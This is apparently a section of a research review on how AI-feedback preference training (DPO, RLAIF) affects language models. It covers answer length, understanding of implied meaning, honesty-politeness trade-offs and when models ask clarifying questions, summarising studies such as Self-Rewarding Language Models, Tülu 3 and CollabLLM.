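Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and score them out of five. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. On a standard set of prompts, the model's average answer length was 1,092 before this training, 1,552 after one round and 2,552 after two. The paper gives no unit, but a follow-up study reports lengths on the same prompts in characters.

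The judge's scoring guide reserved the fifth point for answers "without extraneous information", but an answer could earn the fourth for being comprehensive even if it was slightly unfocused. The guide therefore failed to keep answers short, though the researchers did not test whether answers would have been longer without the line about extraneous information.

Other measures improved as the answers grew longer. The model's judgements agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs before the two rounds and 81.7% afterwards. In a small blind comparison judged by the researchers themselves, the later models beat a fine-tuned baseline by wider margins. A developer who looked only at these figures could miss the change in length. Yuan and colleagues had first fine-tuned the judge on evaluations that matched human rankings, so its preference for length, if it had one, could have come from people.

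Answers can grow even longer when a separate reward model judges them. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of DPO without a length penalty raised the average answer length to about 5,600, roughly three times GPT-4's average. The answers contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. A length penalty prevented most of the increase.

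Later methods control length while building the training pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) subtracts a length penalty from each answer's score and adjusts the penalty until preferred and rejected answers have about the same average length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) treats answers with nearly the top score as equally good and chooses the shortest as the preferred answer. It chooses the longest of the lowest-scoring answers as the rejected one. For example, if scores run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 10% of that range, the preferred answer is the shortest one that scores at least 4.8.

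Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for four rounds on its own judgements, with a control on answer length. Its average answer went from 1,943 to 2,003 characters, while its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. Without the control in training, the answers became excessively verbose. Repeated AI feedback doesn't have to make answers much longer, but this control, like the per-word penalty in the pharmacy example, applies the same rule to every request.

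Training on AI-made labels can even make a model's answers too short. In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain the answers to university questions in biology, medicine and law. They replaced a general judge with two automatic scores. One measured whether an explanation logically implied the correct answer, and the other was a language model's rating of the explanation's quality. In some versions they also penalised length. When they used the logic score alone, training produced short, repetitive snippets.

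GPT-4o-mini, a general AI judge, preferred the wordier explanations from a model without preference training to those from a model trained with DPO in 69% of comparisons. Bao and colleagues treat this as verbosity bias, but they don't compare the judge's verdicts with people's, and the wordier explanations may have been easier for students to follow. Using those verdicts as training labels would have pushed the model back towards longer explanations.

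### How much imitation can explain

A model trained on AI feedback has usually learned to imitate AI-written answers first, so researchers may credit the feedback with habits that came from imitation. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two effects in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*.

One study trained several open models on the same set of user prompts. In the usual arrangement, a model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then learned by DPO from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. This raised most models' win rates by more than ten points compared with imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts. But imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no feedback, worked as well or better. When GPT-4 provided both the answers and the preferences, the feedback added little or nothing. Experiments with Claude instead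 of GPT-4 gave similar results.

The test should have favoured feedback, because the model that provided the preferences also judged the final answers, with the same instructions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that feedback mostly made up for a weak teacher. They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best, in which the student's answers cluster around 40th place and the teacher's around 80th. Feedback improves the student's answers, but the comparisons contain few really good answers to reinforce, so imitating the teacher directly works better. By the same logic, comparing a model's answers with one another can't do much to teach it brevity if it never gives a brief answer.

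The feedback stage also involved some imitation. Each training pair combined one answer from the teacher with one from the student, because this worked better than taking both from the student. When the judge picks the teacher's answer, DPO moves the student towards everything that distinguishes that answer, including its length and tone, whether or not those features affected the judge's choice.

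The choice of model also mattered. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on comparisons between Llama 7B's answers, and Llama 7B on comparisons between Mistral's. Mistral reached a win rate of 68.5%, close to the 71.1% it had reached with its own answers, while Llama rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%. The same feedback can therefore produce different models, and a finished model's behaviour doesn't show what the feedback contributed.

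These experiments measured win rates, not length, and no people judged the answers. Applying the results to style is an inference, but it matches the evidence on MiniCPM-V. That model had learned from long AI-written answers before it received AI feedback, and it was no wordier than a LLaVA model that received no AI feedback.

Human feedback may lengthen answers for a related reason. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may not bother to write long, detailed example answers, but choose such answers when they only have to compare. Fine-tuning on the examples would then teach a model to write briefly, and preference training would lengthen its answers.

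### AI labels or the comparison itself

Human labels also lead to longer answers. Human choices more than doubled the length of the WebGPT answers, and they lengthened summaries of Reddit posts almost as much as AI choices did. With both kinds of label, a judge reads two finished answers and picks one, usually without having asked the question or needing to act on the reply. The judge may favor an answer for extra detail that someone else will have to spend time reading, and may not mind if an answer omits a detail the real reader needs.

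The judge's position can't explain everything. People who vote on Stack Exchange often have a technical problem of their own, and they favoured longer answers more often than WebGPT's paid raters did. Longer technical answers may simply be better, and most voters did not ask the question they are reading about. Still, readers with a real purpose may not always prefer shorter answers.

An AI judge can also increase over-elaboration. In the captioning experiment, replacing one AI judge with another turned very short captions into very long ones, and GPT-4o favoured informative answers about images more often than people did. Human labels should produce less over-elaboration than a judge like that, but would make little difference if the judge's preferences were closer to people's. On the Reddit posts, AI labels added 32 characters to the average summary, and human labels would have added 29.

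## Understanding of implied meaning before and after preference training

Most of the evidence so far concerns how much a model says. Preference training may also change how well a model understands what people mean, and here the results look better for AI feedback. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind RLAIF-V, tested models at three stages of training: after learning only to predict text (the base model), after supervised fine-tuning, and then after DPO.

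### Explaining a choice of words

Each item in the ALTPRAG dataset has a short scene and two replies with much the same content but different effects. In one scene, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The first reply is "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up." The second is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is candid, while the second is a joke that suits people who know each other well. The model must explain in one paragraph what the speaker intends by one of the replies and why someone might choose it over the other.

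GPT-4o wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each. Three of the researchers checked every item, and all three approved 650 of the 1,298. The researchers used each approved pair in both orders, which gave 1,300 test items. They tested 22 models, counting each training stage as a separate model. Six were tested at all three stages, and four Qwen3 models only at the base stage. GPT-4.1 scored each model's explanation from 1 to 10 against the reference. It also compared explanations from different stages and picked the one closer to the reference.

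Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 6 out of 10, and models trained with DPO generally scored 8 or more. The table gives the percentage of direct comparisons that the model from the later training stage won.

| Model | SFT against base | DPO against SFT |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 80.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.4 | 76.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43.2 | 92.3 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 67.6 | 55.3 |
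| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 73.7 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Tülu 3) | 61.3 | 90.4 |

OLMo-2-32B is an exception, because its base version beat the fine-tuned one by 56.7% to 43.2%. The DPO version's very large win over the fine-tuned version may therefore be partly recovery from a bad fine-tuning stage. Recovery can't explain all of it, since the DPO version also beat the base version 85.8% of the time.

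In one printed example, a house painter with a heavy tray of paint asks his brother to move a ladder. The two possible replies are "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now" and "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The base version of OLMo-2-7B answered that the second speaker was not necessarily offering to help, clearly misreading the reply. The fine-tuned version's answer avoided this mistake by leaving out the second reply. The DPO version's answer compared the two replies and pointed out that the second speaker acknowledges an oversight before offering to fix it.

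### Who labelled the preferences

These results count as evidence about AI feedback only if an AI supplied the preferences. The OLMo 2 models and the Tülu 3 versions of Llama come from the Allen Institute for AI, which has documented its training data in unusual detail. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers had four models answer each prompt. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers used the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

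About 93% of the 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model got their labels from AI ratings like these. For the other 19,890, the developers took a request with several constraints, relaxed one of them, and used an answer to the altered request as the rejected answer to the original, so these pairs needed no AI rating. The 70-billion-parameter model's 334,302 pairs included none of this kind.

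*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 developers followed the same recipe with a different pool of answering models, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) adds that GPT-4o again judged the answers on the same four criteria. The DPO stage was therefore RLAIF in the broad sense for five of the six models in the table. OLMoE, which gained least from DPO, has its own recipe.

The last two training columns also compare the same model before and after the feedback, which the referring-expression study did not do for MiniCPM-V. But no copy of the model was trained on human labels, so the result can't show whether a model learns to understand implied meaning better or worse from AI labels than from human ones.

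It is also unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-4o's ratings, because many of the answers came from other models, some stronger than the one being trained. Sharma and colleagues' experiments on imitation suggest that a model might learn to explain people's intentions from well-written answers, no matter which rater chose them.

The Tülu 3 paper reports a test in which five AI judges labeled the same answers to 10,000 prompts, and a separate model was trained on each judge's labels. The models' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3, so replacing one competent AI judge with another evidently made little difference. However, the test included no human judges and no benchmarks of pragmatics.

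The developers also took the prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human preferences, and generated new answers and AI ratings for them. Training on the new version worked better than training on the original. Because the answers had changed as well as the ratings, this result does not show whether AI judgement is better than human judgement.

### Shared tastes and longer explanations

GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations in ALTPRAG, and it had also rated the answers that the models learned from. GPT-4.1, from the same company, compared the models' explanations with the references. A model might therefore score well because it had learned to write in a style that GPT-4o rates highly, without understanding the speakers any better. The annotators' approval means that the references are accurate, but a different and equally perceptive explanation could still lose marks.

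Length is another possible cause, because AI judges often prefer longer answers, and Yu and colleagues don't report a control for it. In the ladder example, the fine-tuned model's explanation has about 117 words and the DPO model's about 178. In another example, about a nervous man on his first skydive, they have about 94 and 161. The Tülu 3 developers tried to reduce the advantage of long answers by dividing the log-probabilities in the DPO loss by the length of each answer. But *Olmo 3* (2025), on a later model from the same institute, reports that preference-data pipelines often encourage overly long responses, and its developers took further steps to keep responses short.

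Most of what the DPO model added in these two examples, however, was a useful comparison between the replies. The task was to explain why someone would choose one reply over the other, and the fine-tuned model's answers included little or nothing about the alternative.

The best evidence against these doubts is the agreement between GPT-4.1 and two trained annotators, who judged 50 pairs of explanations for each comparison of stages. Yu and colleagues report this agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.56 for base against SFT, 0.67 for base against DPO and 0.73 for SFT against DPO.

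Suppose that GPT-4.1 and the annotators each chose the DPO explanation 77% of the time, its average win rate over the fine-tuned versions in the table. They would agree on about 65% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.73 would correspond to agreement on about 90% of pairs, or five disagreements in 50. That is too few to turn DPO's clear lead into a loss, so the improvement is not just an artifact of using GPT-4.1 as the judge.

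Agreement between GPT-4.1 and people doesn't rule out a bias towards longer answers, because people often favour them too. It also doesn't rule out a slant in the references if the annotators relied on them as well. On the 10-point scale, the correlation between GPT-4.1's scores and people's was about 0.85 for the base and fine-tuned models but 0.65 for the DPO models. Most of the DPO models' scores were high and close together, which tends to lower a correlation, but the weaker correlation still makes small differences between good explanations hard to trust.

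### What base models already understood

Researchers used to think that models learned to handle implied meaning mainly from fine-tuning. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023), Ruis, Khan and colleagues asked models whether an indirect reply meant yes or no. Only models fine-tuned with a separate instruction for each example did much better than guessing. As Yu and colleagues point out, these were mainly closed models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell which part of the training was responsible.

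Yu and colleagues repeated the test with newer base models. In the original study, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had answered 57.7% of the questions correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The OLMo 2 base models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, and even the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 63.8%. The questions had been public since 2020, so the newer models may have met some of them in their training text. If that isn't the whole explanation, models now learn a good deal of this skill from ordinary text, before they receive any feedback. In that case, AI feedback builds on an existing ability and perhaps makes the model better at putting it into words.

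### Preference training aimed at implied meaning

General feedback such as GPT-4o's ratings has no criterion for understanding people, but other researchers have built preference data for that purpose. In *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yang and colleagues trained models on preferences derived from annotated datasets of pragmatic and social questions. Preference training worked better than supervised fine-tuning on the same material, and they called it a nearly free lunch because the models' general abilities did not suffer.

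*Understand the Implication* (Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) added written reasoning to this kind of data. In one example, someone asks "Can you make a cake?" and the other person replies "Can birds fly?" The preferred text explains that birds obviously can fly, so the speaker means an obvious yes, and gives the label "yes". The rejected text treats the reply as irrelevant and gives the wrong label.

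GPT-4o-mini wrote the preferred reasoning, but when the researchers tried to generate rejected reasoning by giving it the wrong label and asking for a justification, it mostly argued for the correct label. A linguist therefore wrote 50 templates of mistaken reasoning, based on the misunderstandings that arise when a speaker deliberately breaks a maxim.

They trained three small models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Including the reasoning in the training data raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points over training on the labels alone. It also helped with tasks absent from the training data, such as working out what a sentence takes for granted. With labels alone, DPO beat supervised fine-tuning, as Wu, Yang and colleagues had found. With the reasoning included, supervised fine-tuning usually did better, and one model did slightly worse under DPO than it had with labels alone.

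The templates may be part of the reason. If all the rejected reasoning comes from 50 templates, a model can tell it from the preferred reasoning by the wording and learn little about what the speaker meant. Something similar happened in the RLAIF-V project when people wrote the preferred answers and the model wrote the rejected ones.

Both studies show that preference training can teach a model to interpret people better. They are only indirect evidence about AI feedback, because the correct interpretations came largely from human annotation. In the second study, GPT-4o-mini explained the answers but did not choose between them.

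### Honesty, helpfulness and politeness

Conversation often requires people to balance one norm against another. Someone who is asked for the time will usually round it to the nearest five minutes, but will give the exact minute to a person who is setting a watch. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, treat honesty as Grice's maxim of quality and helpfulness as his maxim of relation, and score a speaker on both:

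utility = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

Here λ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about truth, to 1, for a speaker who cares only about being helpful.

In the main task, the model plays a guide who helps tourists choose mushrooms. Each colour and pattern has a positive, negative or zero value that counts toward a mushroom's tastiness, and the guide may state the value of one feature. Suppose the best mushroom in view is red with spots, red is worth 0 and spots are worth +1. "Spots are +1" is true and helpful. "Spots are +2" is false but still leads the tourist to the right mushroom. "Red is 0" is true but doesn't help the tourist choose.

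Liu and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B with versions trained on human feedback. The trained versions of both models were more truthful and more helpful, but they had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which may explain some of the improvement. In a second experiment, the model played a guide who could only make a given statement or stay silent, and some of the statements were helpful but false. Mixtral prioritized helpfulness in its base version and honesty in its trained version.

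The trained models were still poor at adjusting the balance between honesty and helpfulness on request. People give more weight to whichever one they are told to show. Trained Mixtral became less truthful when the prompt stressed honesty, and trained Llama 2 became less helpful when the prompt stressed helpfulness. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did better. When they reasoned before answering, a prompt that stressed helpfulness shifted their choices much as it shifts people's.

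This is evidence about speaking as well as understanding, since the model has to choose a remark that suits the mushrooms in front of the tourist. But the feedback came from humans, and every remark contained one feature and one number, so the experiment can test whether a guide is relevant but not whether the guide is long-winded.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, included AI-labelled data in a similar study of politeness. In their scenes, a friend has baked a cake, say, and asks an expert how it tasted. The model learns the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight short phrases. People who want to be both informative and kind about a one-star cake tend to choose something like "not amazing". The researchers fitted an extended version of the rational speech act speaker to the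 models' choices:

utility = w₁ × information + w₂ × the listener's feelings + w₃ × the impression the speaker makes

Researchers trained Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4, or HH-RLHF, whose preferences come from people. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information, and HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on the listener's feelings. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

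HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback differ in much more than whether the judge was human or AI, so comparing them is not enough to conclude that AI judges favour facts and human judges favour feelings. HH-RLHF emphasises harmlessness and includes many sensitive conversations. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, reports that the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers received a random instruction, such as to be honest or truthful. The weight on information could therefore come from the prompts or the answers rather than the AI judge.

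The choice of starting model also appeared to matter more than the choice of feedback. Qwen gave information more weight than Llama did with either feedback collection, and the feedback never made the two models converge. The researchers also estimated how much each speaker favored appearing informative over appearing kind, on a scale from 0 to 1. People scored 0.49 even when told to be informative. After DPO, Qwen scored close to 1 with either collection, so if it is blunter than people, the source of the labels doesn't explain why.

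### Why understanding need not show in speech

GPT-4o is the best example of a model that can evidently recognise breaches of Grice's maxims in someone else's reply but still commits them. For ALTPRAG, it wrote explanations of which maxim a reply broke and what the speaker gained by breaking it, and annotators approved hundreds of them. Yet when Ma and colleagues asked it to describe an object, with Grice's maxims in the prompt, most of its words were irrelevant, which breaches the maxim of quantity.

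One difference between the tasks is that ALTPRAG supplies both replies, so the model only has to compare them. A speaker has to think of the possible replies first, and can't choose a short one they haven't thought of. Murthy and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to replace their eight fixed phrases with phrases the models wrote. Smaller models failed to produce a set covering the whole range from a one-star to a five-star cake.

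The rational speech act model suggests another reason. To interpret someone, a listener needs an accurate idea of how people choose their words, including their dislike of wasting them. If a person says "mug", the listener can infer that there is probably only one mug in view, because otherwise the speaker would have said "red mug". A language model can make that inference correctly even if there is no penalty on its own extra words, so it may still say "large red ceramic mug with a handle" when it speaks. Learning more about human speakers improves the inference without adding such a penalty.

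The same AI feedback could improve a model's understanding of implied meaning and make its own replies worse. If the AI judge favors thorough explanations, training on its choices would help the model with ALTPRAG, where a good answer covers the speaker's aim, the social setting and the alternative reply. The same thoroughness would hurt when someone needs to know which cupcake to pick up. In the ladder example, the brother's replies are 11 words each, and the trained model used 178 words to explain why he might choose one of them.

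Models don't always speak worse than they understand. Zhao, in a thesis at the University of Washington, compared polite remarks by people and by models. Models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced the main patterns in human politeness, and when the wording was left open, human evaluators preferred the models' remarks. But the models relied too heavily on strategies for avoiding imposition, such as hedging and indirectness, whereas people also use compliments and expressions of interest.

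A direct test would measure how well a model speaks and listens in the same task at each stage of training. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues) tests models in both roles using a suitable task, based on a party game in which a speaker and a listener communicate about a wide range of concepts. Testing the base, fine-tuned and DPO versions of one model on this task would show whether AI feedback improves speaking as much as listening.

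## Asking, checking and acknowledging in conversation after preference training

Most of the experiments so far judged one reply at a time, but in a conversation, a speaker who doesn't know what the listener needs can ask. Suppose someone types "How do I clean the filter?" without naming the appliance. An assistant could reply with 300 words on dishwashers, coffee machines and vacuum cleaners, and the person would have to find the part that applies. If the assistant asks "Which appliance is it?" and the person replies "the dishwasher", it can answer in 100 words.

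Questions like this are grounding acts, conversational moves that build shared understanding. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied three of them:

- A *clarifying question* checks what the other person meant, as in "Do you mean the dishwasher?"
- An *acknowledgement* signals understanding, as in "I see". The researchers counted a message only if it did nothing else.
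- A *follow-up question* asks for more about something already understood, as in "How long has it been blocked?"

"OK" sounds natural before a follow-up question but odd before a clarifying one, which helps to tell them apart.

### Grounding acts before and after preference training

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons in a chatroom, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. One participant in each conversation acts as the expert. For every message the expert wrote, a model received the conversation up to that point and wrote its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the main act in each message. On conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.89. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

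The next table gives the percentage of the expert's messages that contained each act.

| Conversations | Follow-ups, people | Follow-ups, GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgements, people | Acknowledgements, GPT-3.5 | Clarifying questions, people | Clarifying questions, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
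| Persuasion | 8.2 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 asked about as many follow-up questions as the English teachers did, but it used the other acts much less than people did. The gap in acknowledgements arose partly because the model's replies were often too long to count. A reply that opens with "I understand that feeling" and then gives advice isn't counted as an acknowledgement.

A model could also ask as often as people do but at the wrong moments, so Shaikh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the model and the human expert agreed on where to use each act. When they instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions and show empathy, its follow-up rate in the support conversations rose to 42%, well above the human rate, but kappa reached only 0.26.

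To find out which stage of training was responsible, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example conversations and then trained it with DPO on the AI preferences in *UltraFeedback* (2023), the GPT-4-labelled collection from the politeness study. They also tested existing Llama 7B models trained on human preferences. The results are for the emotional support conversations.

| | People | Mistral, SFT | Mistral, then DPO on AI preferences | Llama, SFT | Llama, then DPO on human preferences |
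|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups (%) | 27.9 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 15.2 | 11.2 |
| Acknowledgements (%) | 12.9 | 12.1 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 16.1 |
| Clarifying questions (%) | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Kappa, follow-ups | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Kappa, acknowledgements | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Kappa, clarifying questions | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The kappa figures for people come from a small separate test in which two counsellors each wrote the next message. The figure for clarifying questions is based on only four cases.

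With AI preferences, only follow-up questions became rarer, although the paper's summary says that preference training reduces grounding acts. Acknowledgements rose above the human rate, and clarifying questions stayed rare throughout. The better evidence of harm is that kappa fell for all three acts as DPO went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 across ten saved versions of the model. Kappa showed no such trend during supervised fine-tuning. The differences between the two Mistral columns are within the margin of error, and all ten versions came from a single training run.

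Kappa fell by a larger proportion in the Llama models, which were trained on human preferences, than in Mistral, though the models and data differ too much to compare the size of the drops. The experiment suggests that preference training in general makes models worse at timing these acts, and gives no reason to single out AI labels as the cause.

The UltraFeedback data may be one reason models ask fewer questions after preference training. Questions appear in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. These figures include every kind of question, and the preferred answers may have been preferred for other reasons. But training can amplify a slight preference, as it does with answer length.

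### Logs of real conversations

In those experiments, models supplied single messages in other people's dialogues. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real use from WildChat, in which people talked to OpenAI models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns with an average F1 of 0.75, which was less accurate than GPT-4 in the earlier study.

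They added a label for *overresponse*, a reply that includes more than the user reasonably asked for, and related it to Grice's maxim of quantity. The label applied to 45% of the chatbots' turns and 5% of the turns by people playing an assistant.

Chatbots asked clarifying questions in 2% of their turns and their users did so in 6%, which is the basis for the paper's headline that chatbots clarify a third as often as people. The result is less clear than that, because the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns. But the chatbots probably had more need to ask, since their users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of turns, compared with 3% for users of human assistants. The collections cover different tasks, which may account for some of these differences.

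Misunderstandings also clustered within conversations. In WildChat, the chance that a user would correct or restate something was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% just after the user had done so. An early failure may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard throughout.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 WildChat prompts, sorted by whether the assistant should ask something before answering. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, almost always answered directly. They did so for 96% of the prompts that needed no question, but asked the appropriate kind of question for only 2% of the others. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing clarification, although many people would welcome a general answer.

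### What a judge of single replies misses

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that models rarely ask clarifying questions because preference judges compare single replies. A question delays the answer and makes the user write again, but its benefit appears in a later reply that the judge never reads.

The filter example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the people who ask mean a dishwasher, a quarter a coffee machine and a quarter a vacuum cleaner. A user gains 10 points from the right instructions, but loses 1 point for every 50 words they read and 1 point for writing another message. The instructions for each appliance take 100 words. The effort of reading a short question is small enough to ignore.

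| Assistant's first reply | Value after one reply | Value after two replies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for all three appliances | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
| Instructions for the dishwasher | 5 − 2 = 3 | 6.5 |
| "Which appliance is it?" | 0 | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |

If the assistant guesses the dishwasher, half of the users finish with 8 points. The other half write back and read a second set of instructions, which leaves them with 10 − 2 − 1 − 2 = 5, so the average is 6.5. The long answer ranks first and the question last if only the first reply is judged, but the order reverses over two replies.

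Both people and AI models would make this mistake if they scored replies this way. Scoring them this way can also encourage over-elaborate replies, because covering every possibility is the best option when the user gets no second turn.

Guessing is better than asking when enough users mean the same thing. If a share p of users mean the dishwasher, guessing is worth 8p + 5(1 − p) over two replies, which exceeds the 7 from asking once p is above two thirds. At 90%, guessing is worth 7.7, so asking wastes the user's time.

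Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a general rule:

value of a question = expected value of the best outcome after the user's reply − value of the best outcome available now

For the filter, asking the user gains 8 − 4 = 4 points, minus 1 point for the user having to reply. If users can correct a wrong guess, as in the table, the net advantage of asking falls from 3 points to 0.5. A question is worth more when a wrong guess is hard to undo, such as when the assistant is about to send an email.

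### Feedback that looks ahead

A judge can take the later benefit into account if it sees how the conversation continues. Getting people to continue thousands of conversations is expensive, so researchers use a simulated user, a language model with a goal that the assistant can't see.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to short factual questions, many of them ambiguous, such as one about "football" that could refer to either of two sports. Each simulated user had one intended answer. The assistant asked a clarifying question, the simulated user replied, and the assistant answered. A clarifying question ranked higher if it led to the intended answer for more users, and these rankings supplied the pairs for DPO. A second set of models learned from a reward model trained on preferences between single replies, which scored each clarifying question on its own.

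The table compares the final answers with the ones the users wanted, on an F1 scale from 0 to 100. All the models in the table always asked a question first.

| Starting model | Before preference training | Reward for the question alone | Reward for the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead added five to seven points, while the ordinary reward model added little or nothing for two of the three models. Some advantage was likely because the look-ahead training rewarded what the test measured. The simulated users also knew the answer to their own question, which real users don't. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer word for word, but hints could remain. Asking a clarifying question did raise Llama 2's score on questions with only one meaning, from 25.4 to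 38.3.

The models were better at learning what to ask than when to ask. When Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, it asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer tasks: writing a document, writing code and solving a maths problem. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini played the user for a few more turns, and the reply earned the average score of the resulting conversations:

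score = task success − penalty for length (at most 1) + AI judge's rating of interactivity (0 to 1)

One printed example shows the reversal seen in the filter table. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other reply asks about the user's preferences. An AI judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the look-ahead score was much higher for the questions, which led to a correct program.

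The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on these scores in several ways. The next table shows results for the version that used DPO with freshly generated conversations. Length is the number of tokens the model wrote per conversation with a simulated user.

| Task | Length before | Length when told to ask questions | Length after training | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
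| Document (similarity to a target text) | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 | 32.2 | 36.8 |
| Code (% passing tests) | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| Maths (% correct) | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 | 11.0 | 16.5 |

AI feedback made these conversations more successful and 18% to 30% shorter. The score penalised length directly, so the reduction may not be due entirely to looking ahead.

On a separate set of questions about short passages, the model trained on the coding task asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, and in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%. The gap between the two rates grew from 7 points to 25, so the model had become better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it also asked more needless questions. The interactivity rating may have encouraged these by rewarding engagement for its own sake.

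Real users still preferred the trained model. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with the original model, the original model told to ask questions, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. They also finished 15.6% sooner than people using the model that had only been told to ask questions. One participant said that model asked the same questions "over and over", and a participant using the trained model similarly complained of having to repeat information.

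Pranav M R and colleagues left less room for rewarding questions as such. They began with very detailed descriptions of images, removed some of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, could question a simulated user who had the full description but was told to answer only what the assistant asked. It then wrote its own description, and its reward was

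reward = missing details recovered ÷ details removed

This formula rewards a question only if it elicits a missing detail, however polite or lively the question is. Some simulated users ran out of patience, so the assistant had a reason to ask its most useful questions first. If a picture of a family at breakfast is for a furniture catalogue, for example, asking about the table might matter more than asking about the food.

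In a test with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped users match a reference picture more closely than the original model did, with fewer questions and in less time. This is direct evidence that the training benefited listeners. The training needed no human conversations or preferences. However, matching a picture is an unusually well-defined goal, whereas someone who asks for help with a difficult letter may not know all the details until the assistant asks.

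### Simulated users and real people

An assistant trained with a simulated user learns what suits that user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters by training copies of one small model with different simulated users. The judges, scoring guide and training method stayed the same. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, which is the usual approach. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on real people's messages from WildChat.

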